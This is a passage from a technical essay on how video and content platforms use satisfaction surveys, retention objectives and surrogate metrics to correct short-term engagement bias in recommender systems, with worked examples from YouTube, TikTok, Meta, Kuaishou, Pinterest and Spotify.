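The platform also has to estimate the response probabilities, and it can use every survey it showed to do so, including those people ignored. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues had one network predict both satisfaction and the chance of an answer. Because ignored surveys outnumbered answered ones by about fifty to one, they trained the response part on equal numbers of each and then rescaled its predictions to the true rate. This made training faster and the predictions more accurate.

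Weighting works only if, among people with the same features, whether someone answers does not depend on how satisfied they are. Each light user who answers stands in for 19 who didn't, and the calculation assumes that those 19 felt the same on average.

Suppose instead that satisfied light users answer 8% of the time and dissatisfied ones 3%. Light users as a group still answer 5% of the time, so the weights stay the same. But about 64% of their answers are now positive, although only 40% of light users are satisfied. The weighted estimate is now 67%, but the true figure is still 48%. The platform could not detect this error from its own records, because it doesn't know how the people who ignored the survey felt.

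This is a realistic worry. The Google researchers write that people tend to respond only when they feel strongly about an item. Weighting cannot correct for any part of that strength of feeling that the features don't capture.

Large weights also make the estimate noisier. In the example, 120 weighted answers contain about as much information as 61 unweighted ones, and a careless answer from one light user counts as much as 20 people's. The researchers therefore capped their weights, which made the estimate more stable but added some bias. In the example, a cap of 10 would give an estimate of 53%, between the raw rate and the true one.

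With weighting, the model made smaller errors on people who seldom answer surveys and no larger errors on everyone else, though the researchers could check this only on people who did answer. In a live test, dissatisfying experiences became less common, especially among people with low response rates.

If a new feed makes annoyed users less likely to answer the survey, its satisfaction rate will rise even if nobody is happier. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment in live tests doesn't remove this problem.

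### YouTube's ranker and Google's satisfaction reward

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Zhao and others describes how YouTube used a deep neural network to predict survey answers and then used the predictions in ranking.

The Google paper on response bias describes a similar system, though it doesn't name the platform. A model is trained on survey answers to predict satisfaction, and many of its inputs are records of behaviour, such as the user's recent activity and the video's overall popularity. The ranking stage then uses the predicted satisfaction alongside predictions of engagement. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, 2024) describes a later YouTube system that combines predictions of short-term behaviour with the aim of increasing long-term satisfaction.

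Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues used satisfaction predictions earlier in the process, in a candidate generator rather than a ranking model. They first described the design in a preprint, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022), and tested it on a large platform, presumably YouTube.

The generator uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its past choices. It assigns each video a probability of being recommended, and training raises the probabilities of recommendations that earned high rewards. The older version rewarded only engagement.

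The new version adds a *satisfaction imputation network*, a small network that fills in the missing survey answers. Its inputs are the numerical summaries of users and videos that the generator has already learned from behaviour. It learns from survey answers whether a person would give four or five stars, but its training cannot alter those summaries. The new reward is:

reward = engagement reward × predicted probability of satisfaction

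Suppose the engagement reward is minutes watched, and a video's score is that reward multiplied by the chance that the video satisfies the viewer. Ten minutes of a video with a 0.9 chance earn 9 points, while twenty minutes of one with a 0.7 chance earn 14, so the longer video still scores higher despite being less likely to satisfy. In live tests, this multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

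Setting the reward to zero when the predicted probability is below 0.75 worked better. The twenty-minute video now gets no reward. Above this cut-off, longer videos still get a higher reward, as they do in valued watch time.

Most answers were positive, so the researchers had to stop the network from predicting that everyone is happy. They gave negative answers three or five times the weight, then adjusted the predictions back to the true proportions. They also trained the generator on engagement alone until the imputation network was accurate enough to use.

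The live test lasted over a month. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the satisfaction network was not trained on either.

Survey answers were so scarce that the main measure of success was a prediction from a separate model, which estimated how satisfied people were with everything they watched. By that estimate, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The separate model has different inputs and a different structure, which makes it less likely to repeat the first model's errors, but both could still be wrong in the same direction if they learned from the same skewed pool of respondents. The likes and dismissals are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone answering a survey.

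### TikTok's model of dislikes and complaints

*USM* describes TikTok's system, which predicts particular survey answers. One survey asks whether people liked a video, and another asks whether it is suitable for the platform. People who say a video is unsuitable can then choose a reason, such as sexual or violent content.

The model has a separate output for each reason. For the first survey, it predicts the chance that someone chooses "I don't like it" and lumps the other two options together. It therefore cannot distinguish a video people enjoyed from one they felt neutral about. The predictions go straight into the value formula:

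final score = Σ (weight × P(survey answer)) + other scores

The other scores include predicted likes and follows. A negative weight on "I don't like it" would move a video down the feed if the model predicts that this user will dislike it.

The survey answers again supply the labels. The inputs are basic attributes and general-purpose representations of the user, video and creator, which the wider system presumably learned from behaviour. A second model predicts who will answer a survey, and one of its most important inputs is the number of surveys a person has already completed. TikTok uses this model's predictions for inverse propensity weighting.

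TikTok tests its models with a measure called AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Weighting raised the AUC for the satisfaction survey from 0.742 to 0.766, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer.

The results are weaker for sexual content. Among the least responsive quarter, the unweighted model predicted 74% fewer complaints than people made, and the weighted model still predicted 46% fewer. Better model design also seems to remove most of the gain in overall accuracy from weighting. After TikTok added components that adapt the model to factors such as language, region and device, weighting raised the satisfaction AUC only from 0.7720 to 0.7722.

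A feed compares videos for one person, so the most important AUC is the one calculated within each person's answers. TikTok can't calculate it, because few people answer surveys about several videos. It uses engagement instead, checking the satisfaction output against likes, shares and favourites, and the other outputs against reports and dislikes. This is a sensible check for a broken model, but it's an odd way to judge a model that should improve on engagement, because one that only reproduced each person's likes would score very well.

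In live tests of the weighted model, survey complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44% and those about unsuitable videos by 3.53%. After the full launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Retention rose by 0.01% in a long-running test of the new components. The paper gives no live figure for the share of people who said they liked a video, so these results are evidence only that people had fewer bad experiences.

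### Meta's layer on top of existing predictions

Meta relies more openly on engagement signals to predict survey answers. The main ranking model for Facebook Reels predicts many user actions, and Meta feeds those predictions into a small additional model called UTIS (User True Interest Survey), along with data about the video and the user's behaviour and interests. Meta trains UTIS on answers to the question about how well a video matches the viewer's interests, after converting the five-point scale to a yes or no. It also weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who responded.

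The resulting score enters the value formula, where it gives promising videos a modest boost and demotes poor matches. Meta also uses the score at the retrieval stage, to revise its record of each user's interests and to train the models that find candidates. The value formula can only reorder the videos that retrieval finds, so if retrieval never finds a niche video about sourdough, the video won't appear in the baker's feed, however heavily the formula weights satisfaction.

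Meta compared UTIS with its earlier rules for guessing interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Meta doesn't state how many videos were real matches, but together these percentages imply about 39%. For every 1,000 videos in the survey, the results would look roughly like this:

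| | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly predicted matches | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

If 39% of videos are matches, a system that called every video a bad match would be right 61% of the time, more often than the earlier rules were. UTIS therefore improves on a very weak baseline. Meta doesn't report whether UTIS predicts survey answers better than the main model's engagement predictions do on their own, which would be a harder test.

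Meta then ran an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure. These gains are much larger than those Google or TikTok reported, but they are hard to interpret because Meta does not give the length of the test or the uncertainty around the results.

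### Kuaishou's separate path for survey answers

Mixing survey answers into ordinary training is also difficult, because if a model gets more than 10,000 behavioural records for each answer, it will learn mostly from the records. Li, He and colleagues also object to training a separate satisfaction model and then adding it to the recommender, because such a model responds slowly to new answers. Their system, EASQ, instead reserves part of the ranking model for the answers and updates that model continuously.

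The main network converts information about a user and a video into a list of numbers, h. A small add-on converts the same information into an adjustment, c. The add-on uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to adjust a large network by training relatively few extra parameters. The model then splits into two branches:

input to the main branch = h + c, with c held fixed

input to the satisfaction branch = h + c, with h held fixed

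"Held fixed" means that training a branch cannot change that part of its input. Behavioural records train the main branch and h, while survey answers train the satisfaction branch and c. The main branch can therefore use what the add-on has learned from surveys, but training on the far more plentiful behavioural data cannot overwrite it.

Both branches learn from pairs of videos. If someone's behaviour favours one video over the other, training moves the main branch toward scoring that video higher. The satisfaction branch learns the same way from pairs in which people called one video satisfying and the other unsatisfying.

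Survey answers also influence the main branch through an extra *preference loss*, a penalty that training tries to reduce. Kuaishou adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on human choices between two outputs. For a satisfying video A and an unsatisfying video B:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(main score of A ÷ satisfaction score of A) − log(main score of B ÷ satisfaction score of B)])

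where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the main branch raises A relative to B.

In ordinary DPO, the scores in the denominators come from a frozen copy of the model, which limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. A frozen copy would soon be out of date in a feed whose model trains continuously, so Kuaishou uses the current satisfaction branch instead. If that branch scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.4, while the main branch scores them 0.5 and 0.6, the branches disagree about the order. But the formula pushes the main branch toward A only about 4% harder than if the ratio of A's score to B's were the same in both branches, because the multiplier of 0.1 shrinks the effect of the disagreement. With scores like these, the loss mostly pushes the main branch steadily toward whatever people called satisfying.

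Only the main branch's score determines the ranking. The satisfaction branch exists to train it and adds no separate term to the value formula.

The researchers tested offline whether EASQ could rank videos in line with people's answers. It put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time in one part of the app and 51.1% in another, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best competing method. The competitors included a rebuilt version of Google's imputation network. Removing the add-on hurt EASQ's results most, though removing the preference loss also hurt them. Every method in the main results table used survey answers in training, so the table shows that EASQ makes better use of those answers than its rivals but doesn't measure how much they add to behaviour alone.

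Kuaishou then ran a seven-day live test on 5.1% of its main traffic. In the two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent and shares by about 2%. Its seven-day retention measure rose by 0.04%.

Kuaishou also reports that its "Q-rate", which appears to be the share of questionnaires on which people chose satisfied or dissatisfied, rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. If that is what it measures, the new ranking changed how often people gave a definite answer as well as what they answered, and some of the rise in satisfaction could come from a different mix of respondents.

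### Can engagement predictions correct themselves?

Survey answers show which patterns of engagement go with satisfaction. A model trained on them can therefore help correct engagement signals, even though its inputs are engagement predictions that the platform already had.

Here is a simplified example. Suppose a platform ranks videos by the probability of a click plus half the probability that someone who clicks will finish. It then trains a survey layer on those same two predictions. The layer learns that clicks reveal nothing about satisfaction and that finishing is a good sign:

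| | Misleading video | Honest video |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of finishing after a click | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Original score | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Original score plus predicted satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Adding predicted satisfaction reverses the order of the two videos. The survey layer adds no new information about either one, but it corrects the weight the formula gave to clicks.

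A layer whose only inputs are engagement predictions can't distinguish between videos for which those predictions are identical. For example, viewers might leave a useful tutorial on fixing a leaking tap after forty seconds and abandon a dull video at the same point. If every engagement prediction is the same for both, the layer must give them the same score, however many survey answers it is trained on. To score them differently, it needs another input, such as what the videos are about or what the user was searching for.

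Google's data suggest that behaviour is useful but leaves a lot out. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues analysed more than two million interactions with survey answers. People generally finished more of the videos they rated highly, but their ratings varied a great deal even among videos they had watched to the same point. Adding time spent to the video's identity and creator considerably improved the predictions. (This was the time a person had actually spent. When ranking a video that someone hasn't seen yet, a platform has only a prediction of it.)

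Using a video's identity instead of engagement predictions only partly avoids the problem. The system usually learns its numerical representation of a video from who watched it and what they watched next. A misleading video about a Wimbledon match and the genuine highlights may attract a similar audience, so their representations could be similar too. With enough survey answers, the system could learn to tell them apart, but a new video has hardly any.

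Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers about returning to the platform shared little information with any single engagement signal. Yet to predict those answers at scale, they used a model whose inputs include predicted engagement, details of the content and signs of negative feedback. This is consistent with their finding, because several weak signals may predict more together than any one does alone. But if the answers are valuable because they differ from engagement, a model that relies on engagement will probably miss some of that difference. A correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers would leave most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

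The way the score enters ranking also limits the correction. Bakhshi and colleagues boost a video only if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and demote it only if the chance is below 0.38. This is prudent with a weak model, but the survey changes nothing for the many videos in between. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.030%, give or take 0.026.

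The most informative test would compare two satisfaction models, one with engagement predictions among its inputs and one without, on videos that people finished but rated poorly or abandoned but rated highly. If the model with engagement inputs did better on those videos, the worry about circularity would largely disappear. If it did better only where ratings and behaviour already agree, its higher overall accuracy would be misleading. *USM*, Meta's account of UTIS, and Li, He and colleagues don't report this comparison.

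## Retention and long-term value as objectives

Very few users answer surveys, but platforms record whether each user comes back. Retention data therefore avoids the problems of low response rates and careless taps, and it can reflect a whole evening's viewing instead of one video. However, it is much harder to tell which recommendations brought people back, and whether they returned because they valued what they saw.

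### Four meanings of "long-term"

Companies use "long-term" for at least four quantities. *Return rate* is the share of users who come back within a stated period, such as the next day. *Days active* is the number of days in a week on which someone opens the app. *Discounted future reward* adds up some reward over a user's later actions or visits, and counts distant ones for less:

discounted future reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

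where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. *Future satisfaction* is how happy people will be with their later visits, which a platform can only estimate.

Suppose one person checks an app for five minutes every day out of habit. Another watches cooking videos for half an hour on Sunday and again the following Saturday. With γ = 0.9 per day, their weeks look like this:

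| | Daily checker | Weekend cook |
|---|---|---|
| Back the next day? | Yes | No |
| Days active | 7 | 2 |
| Discounted minutes watched | 26 | 46 |
| Visits they were glad they made | 1 | 2 |

The checker comes out ahead on return rate and days active, and the cook on discounted watch time and satisfaction.

Discounted reward also depends on when the platform stops adding up rewards. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a video system at the Chinese company Tencent that adds up rewards only until the session ends. The reward combines play time, how much of a video people finish, and actions such as likes and shares. The objective is therefore engagement within one session, although the title refers to long-term satisfaction. Tencent chose the weights by studying how each action related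 to later time in the app, and the system raised time in the app by 2.55%.

### Why retention is hard to learn from

Changes in retention are rare and slow. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million infrequent users of a Google platform, presumably YouTube. Only 2.3% had become frequent users five months later. When the researchers extended the period to ten months, the median time to become a frequent user was 14 weeks. Some people changed within a month, while others went back and forth for much longer.

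As with user-level surveys, the platform can't easily tell which items led a user to return, and the cause may have been a notification or a rainy day. Suppose one excellent video raises the chance that a viewer returns tomorrow from 70% to 70.1%. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 3.3 million people in each group to detect that increase. Detecting a rise in click rate from 10% to 12% would take fewer than 4,000 per group.

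Even a change to the whole feed takes time to affect retention. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of the eventual effect.

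*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a short test can also get the direction of a change's effect wrong, because people are always joining and leaving. Suppose 1,000 people join an app each month and 5% of its users leave, which keeps the total at 20,000. A change then raises viewing from 30 to 31.5 minutes a day per user, but also raises the share of users who leave each month to 6%. After one month, total viewing is up by about 4%. Eventually the app shrinks to about 16,700 users, and total viewing is down by 12.5%.

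### Training a system to bring people back sooner

Reinforcement learning can in principle handle delayed rewards, because it credits earlier choices with what happens later. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes how Kuaishou applied it to retention. The system minimises the total time users spend away, measured from the last request of one session to the first request of the next. This gives Kuaishou a number after every session instead of a yes or no weeks later. But a short gap does not necessarily mean that a user is satisfied, because someone who keeps closing the app in irritation and reopening it has much shorter gaps than someone who enjoys an hour of videos and returns the next evening.

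Heavy users also return quickly whatever they see. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, correct for this in Kuaishou's video search by comparing each gap with that user's own history. Leaving out a small stabilising term, their reward is:

reward = (1 − rephrased) × [α × e^(−gap ÷ (T × usual gap)) + (1 − α) × returned next day]

"Rephrased" is 1 if the user reworded the search after seeing the results and 0 otherwise, "returned next day" is 1 if the user came back the next day and 0 otherwise, and α and T are settings. Let α = 0.5 and T = 1, and suppose two people each search again after five hours and also return the next day. The reward is 0.80 for the person who usually searches again after ten hours and 0.50 for the one who usually does so after one hour. If either person had reworded the search, the reward would be 0.

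The researchers call this a satisfaction reward. They support it by showing that retained users reword fewer searches and have shorter gaps, which is evidence that the reward's components correlate with retention. These records can't show whether people with high scores were satisfied.

### When an early measurement can replace retention

Many platforms look for a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of an outcome that takes too long to observe. Medical researchers do the same when they judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol. Predicting the outcome is not enough to make a surrogate valid. The classic condition is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate:

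E[outcome | surrogate, treatment] = E[outcome | surrogate]

Among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the new feed should be as likely to stay as those who had the old one.

The condition can fail. Suppose in past experiments, every extra minute of daily viewing in the first week raised the share of users still active after three months by half a percentage point. The platform then lets through more misleading titles. Daily viewing rises by four minutes because people try several videos before finding the one they wanted, so the surrogate predicts a gain of two points. But people also stop trusting the feed, which lowers the share by five points. The true effect is a loss of three points. The surrogate's prediction has the wrong sign because the loss of trust lowered retention directly, not through viewing time.

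A surrogate can also mislead because it shares a cause with the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of free time. People with plenty of it watch more this week and are more likely to still be using the service in three months, but a feed that makes busy people watch more doesn't give them more free time. In a 21-month experiment on how many ads the radio service Pandora played, methods that relied on ordinary usage records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

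A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome when teams optimize for it directly. For example, if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could send everyone a notification on day 7. That would raise activity that day without necessarily changing activity on day 60.

Permanent changes violate the condition almost by definition, because the new feed keeps choosing people's videos long after the early measurement ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a framework that models the long-term effect using users' attributes, their short-term behaviour and which version they had. The framework outperformed existing methods in two experiments at the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users.

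Surrogates still seem to work fairly well for everyday decisions. In 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. Workshop participants also said the short-run value of the same metric is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. But the exceptions they listed include changes to quality and relevance signals, where one would expect short-term engagement bias to matter most. Platforms also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long-run record contains few dramatic failures.

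### Google's surrogates for visiting more often

Wang, Sharma and colleagues looked for early behaviours that predicted which infrequent users would become frequent ones. Users who made this change explored more topics over time but also concentrated more on their favourites. A model that used only the first four weeks of behaviour predicted the change five months later with an AUC of 0.691, where 0.5 is chance. Among people who had consumed a similar number of items, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.63, so some of the model's predictive power probably came from differences in how active people already were.

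Two behaviours predicted the change most consistently: the spread of a person's viewing across topics and the time between their visits to the homepage. The researchers tried each as part of the reward for a reinforcement-learning recommender. The topic version was:

new reward = original reward × e^(5 × change in topic spread)

Topic spread here is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each topic's share of viewing. Suppose someone has watched eight cooking videos and two DIY videos in the past two weeks. The reward for another DIY video would be multiplied by about 1.53, and the reward for another cooking video by about 0.88. The homepage version multiplied the reward by 11 if the person soon returned to the homepage and watched something long enough to count.

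In live tests, the topic reward increased a measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and both gains grew over time. The homepage reward increased visits, mainly among infrequent users, and also increased the number of items people were satisfied with. These tests are much better evidence than the predictions because random assignment rules out free time as an explanation. They don't show that variety itself brought people back, since the new reward could have changed the feed in other ways.

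### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube uses its Learned Ranking Function to include long-term value in the ranking stage. The system feeds predictions of user behaviour into a small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters instead of combining them in a weighted sum. The network learns how much reward tends to follow when a person clicks a video.

The main reward is the user's satisfaction with each watch. Wu and colleagues say they measure it much as Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues did, which suggests that it comes from a model trained on survey answers. The system adds up the discounted rewards that follow a click and compares the total with what would follow if the person left the page without clicking:

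lift = expected future reward after clicking the video − expected future reward after leaving the page

Leaving has some value because the person may find something through search or the homepage, or come back later. Suppose leaving is worth 5 points, clicking video X leads to 6 points in total, and clicking video Y leads to 8. X then has a lift of 1 and Y a lift of 3. Without subtracting the 5, X would look three-quarters as valuable as Y, when it adds only a third as much.

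The system also needs to know how people use a list. It assumes that they look at the top video, then click it, leave the page or move on to the next one. The expected value of the whole list is therefore:

value of list = value of leaving + Σ P(click on video) × lift

The chance that someone clicks the third video depends on whether they get that far. Wu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the best order ranks videos by:

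score = p_click ÷ (p_click + p_abandon) × lift

where p_click and p_abandon are the chances that someone looking at the video will click it or leave the page. Consider two videos with a lift of 3:

| | p_click | p_abandon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Video B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

B goes first even though it gets half as many clicks, because it rarely makes people leave, so most of them will still see A. The two videos add an average of 0.3 × 0.92 × 3 = 0.828 points with B first, compared with 0.81 with A first.

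YouTube tested the system in stages, in experiments that lasted weeks. The first version, which multiplied the predicted click rate by lift, raised the main satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Replacing the click rate with the click-and-abandon ratio added 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). YouTube then tried setting the value of leaving to zero. The part of the metric that came from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the metric for all of YouTube fell by 0.46%. Recommendations on one page can apparently improve that page's results by drawing viewers away from better videos elsewhere on the site.

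YouTube also has secondary objectives, and its system adjusts their weights automatically so that routine updates don't upset the balance between objectives. The same change to the model moved one secondary objective by 13.15% before YouTube added the automatic adjustment and by 1.46% afterwards.

These results are good evidence that the system increases the metric it optimises, but weaker evidence about the long term, because the system learns from only the past few days of each user's activity and Wu and colleagues report no retention figures. Lift also measures only activity on YouTube. If a student leaves to go back to revising, the revision doesn't count towards it, whereas in Anwar and colleagues' model it would count in favour of letting the student go.

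### How Spotify learns before the outcome arrives

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later, but for a new show it has to wait two months to find out. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a *bandit* problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses between options and learns how good they are by trying them. The reward for recommending a show is the listener's average engagement with it over the next 60 days.

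Spotify estimates each show's eventual reward from whatever it has observed so far, because waiting 60 days would make learning very slow and rewarding the first play would favour shows that people try once and drop. A *Bayesian filter* maintains the estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It starts from the usual results for older shows and updates both numbers each day as new listening data arrives.

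Suppose an established show is almost certain to average 7 days of listening out of 60, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Based on similar shows, the best estimate for a new one is 5 days, with a standard deviation of 2. After a week, the estimate from its early listening alone is 8 days, also with a standard deviation of 2. The filter weights the new show's two estimates equally because they are equally uncertain, so the combined estimate is 6.5 days, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

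The system then uses *Thompson sampling*. For each recommendation, it draws a random value from its probability distribution for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. The new show would be recommended about 16% of the time before the first week's data and about 36% afterwards. The system keeps recommending it because it might be better than the established show, but does so less often if later listening is disappointing.

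Early listening can be an imperfect surrogate in this method because the actual 60-day results gradually replace the guesses and correct mistakes about a show. The filter could still be wrong at first about an unusual show, such as a six-part series that people love and finish in a week. The researchers derive a limit on how much reward the method loses compared with always choosing the best show, and the limit is tighter when early listening is more informative about the final result.

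Spotify reports large benefits in A/B tests and now uses the idea in its main recommender. Because the outcome concerns one show, the company doesn't have to guess which of many recommendations brought someone back to the app. The outcome is still an engagement signal, but it is much harder to get two months of listening with a misleading title than to get a click.

### Pinterest's saved Pins and deeper sessions

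Pinterest, where people collect images and links called Pins, uses saves to connect return visits to particular items. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) counts a saved Pin as revisited if the user sees it again on their own profile the same day, or taps on it there within a week. Daily taps of this kind equal about 9% of daily saves. The ranking model predicts the chance that someone will save and revisit a Pin, and the value formula gives this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

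Pinterest tested the change for two months, with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18% per user, total time in the app rose by 0.39% and active users rose by about 0.1%. The company's records had already shown that people who revisit sooner are active on more days over the next month. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that active people may simply return sooner, which could explain the pattern in those records but not the gains in the live test.

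The effect varied by subject. People often save Pins about DIY, parenting and health but revisit them relatively rarely. Under the new ranking, saves tended to fall for the subjects with the lowest predicted chance of a save and revisit, including finance and health. Someone who has fixed a leaking tap has no reason to look at the instructions again, so this signal can count against useful Pins.

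Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, screening about 1,000 candidate signals. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of them reached that level. The model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70.

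Clicking on Pins and looking briefly at many subjects went from good signs to bad ones once the researchers accounted for how many Pins people saw and compared each person with their own recent behaviour. Saving Pins and exploring several subjects in depth remained good signs. This complicates Google's finding about variety, because topic entropy doesn't distinguish a glance at five subjects from real interest in them.

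Pinterest based three rewards on these results and tested them on the home feed. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, giving less weight to later ones. It raised "successful sessions" by 0.36%, and weekly active users rose by 0.1%. Successful sessions are a loose measure, since a session counts if it includes even one action such as a search or save. Another reward favors Pins unlike any of the user's existing interests, and it increased the share of weekly users with two or more uses for the app by 0.18%.

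The remaining reward is a penalty for Pins that people open and close almost at once. The first version used a cut-off of one second for everyone and improved the home feed's overall results. Longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less active users and that the home feed was taking engagement from other parts of the app. Pinterest lowered the cut-off to half a second for those users. In a month-long test of the new version, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

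The case for rewarding deeper sessions is weaker. Pinterest found that deeper actions are correlated with longer sessions, and that people return about 2.2 hours sooner after a session of more than five minutes than after a shorter one. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues say that this evidence is observational. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, content that is hard to stop watching also lengthens sessions, so a long session may not be one that people wanted.

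### Does coming back show that people value the platform?

Retention arguably reflects what users value better than engagement does. People can let the next video play without deciding anything, but they have to open the app to return tomorrow, and by then the pull of the last video has worn off. This is why users in the two-system model return only if a visit is worth something to them.

Habit weakens this argument, because someone who opens an app out of habit may not be deciding anything either. Reminders can also greatly increase return visits. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment with badges, the small counts that appear on an app's icon. Daily active users rose by 7% at first, and the effect later settled at 2.5%. Badges don't improve the Pins, yet their lasting effect was about 25 times the 0.1% gain from ranking by revisits. The comparison is rough, because the tests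 were about ten years apart and used slightly different measures. Some people may also have been glad of the reminder. But a team rewarded only for retention would have good reason to work on badges instead of the feed.

People may also return because they lack alternatives, like a football fan whose club posts on only one app. A/B tests partly address this problem because both groups lack the same alternatives, so that lack can't by itself explain why one group returns more. But captive users will put up with a worse feed, so a retention test could miss harm to the people least able to leave.

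Fear of missing out is a harder problem. Suppose students in a class share plans and jokes on an app, and the posts disappear at midnight. Each visit wastes time and lowers a student's well-being by 1 point, but missing a day lowers it by 5, so everyone visits daily even though they would all be better off if the app didn't exist. If the feed then promotes more disappearing posts, missing a day might lower well-being by 8 points, and retention would rise. Random assignment can't rule out this explanation for the rise, because the new feed itself made missing a day worse.

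A rise in retention in a randomised test therefore shows that the change made people more likely to visit, but not that it made the visits better. Platforms could learn more by checking whether people were satisfied with the additional visits. YouTube includes a similar check in its ranking objective, where a future visit adds little to the reward if the model predicts that the person will be dissatisfied with it.

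### Changing people's tastes to suit the feed

Satisfaction and retention are ambiguous evidence of long-term value if the platform has changed what satisfies its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that systems optimised over long horizons have an incentive to change users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it.

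Suppose a viewer gets 6 points of enjoyment from a visit full of varied videos and 5 from one full of pranks. After five visits of pranks, they develop a taste for them and get 9 points from each later prank visit. A system that maximizes enjoyment one visit at a time will always show varied videos, for a total of 120 points over twenty visits. A system that maximizes the total over all twenty will show only pranks, for 160 points (five visits at 5 and fifteen at 9).

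Most of the systems described above have short horizons, which limits what they could gain from slow changes in users' tastes. Longer horizons would help them capture long-term value but would also strengthen the incentive to change those tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, even a system that looked only one step ahead pushed users toward the same preferences, though less strongly.

They propose that platforms estimate these effects before launching a new system. A model trained on past behaviour learns how people's choices change after they see different items, then simulates how the same people would change under the new system. The platform compares the result with "safe shifts", which are changes it has some reason to trust. One option is to treat only a user's initial preferences as safe. Another is to use the way preferences would develop under random recommendations, as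 a rough substitute for having no recommender. The platform then penalises the difference:

penalty = Σ (value of the chosen items to the user as changed − value of the same items to the user after a safe shift)

If pranks would have stayed at 5 points under the safe shift, each of the fifteen later visits carries a penalty of 4. Showing pranks throughout now scores 100 instead of 160, so the system selects the varied videos.

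In the simulations, the penalty prevented the unwanted shifts, and users still engaged. The simulated users followed an existing model of how preferences change, and the method assumes that the platform knows how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

The penalty would also discourage some changes that people welcome. A listener who comes to love jazz through a feed has moved away from their initial tastes, and probably from the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. Pinterest's reward for new interests is meant to cause roughly this kind of change. Later satisfaction surveys can't show which changes were good, because the jazz fan and the prank fan will both answer according to their new tastes.

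## Whether these signals reduce short-term engagement bias

Higher satisfaction scores alone are weak evidence that surveys or retention objectives reduce short-term engagement bias. A feed can raise its scores by changing what its users like, as Carroll and colleagues warn. It can also raise them by getting better at finding videos that people both watch and enjoy, which is worthwhile but doesn't reduce the bias.

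### Two conditions for a real correction

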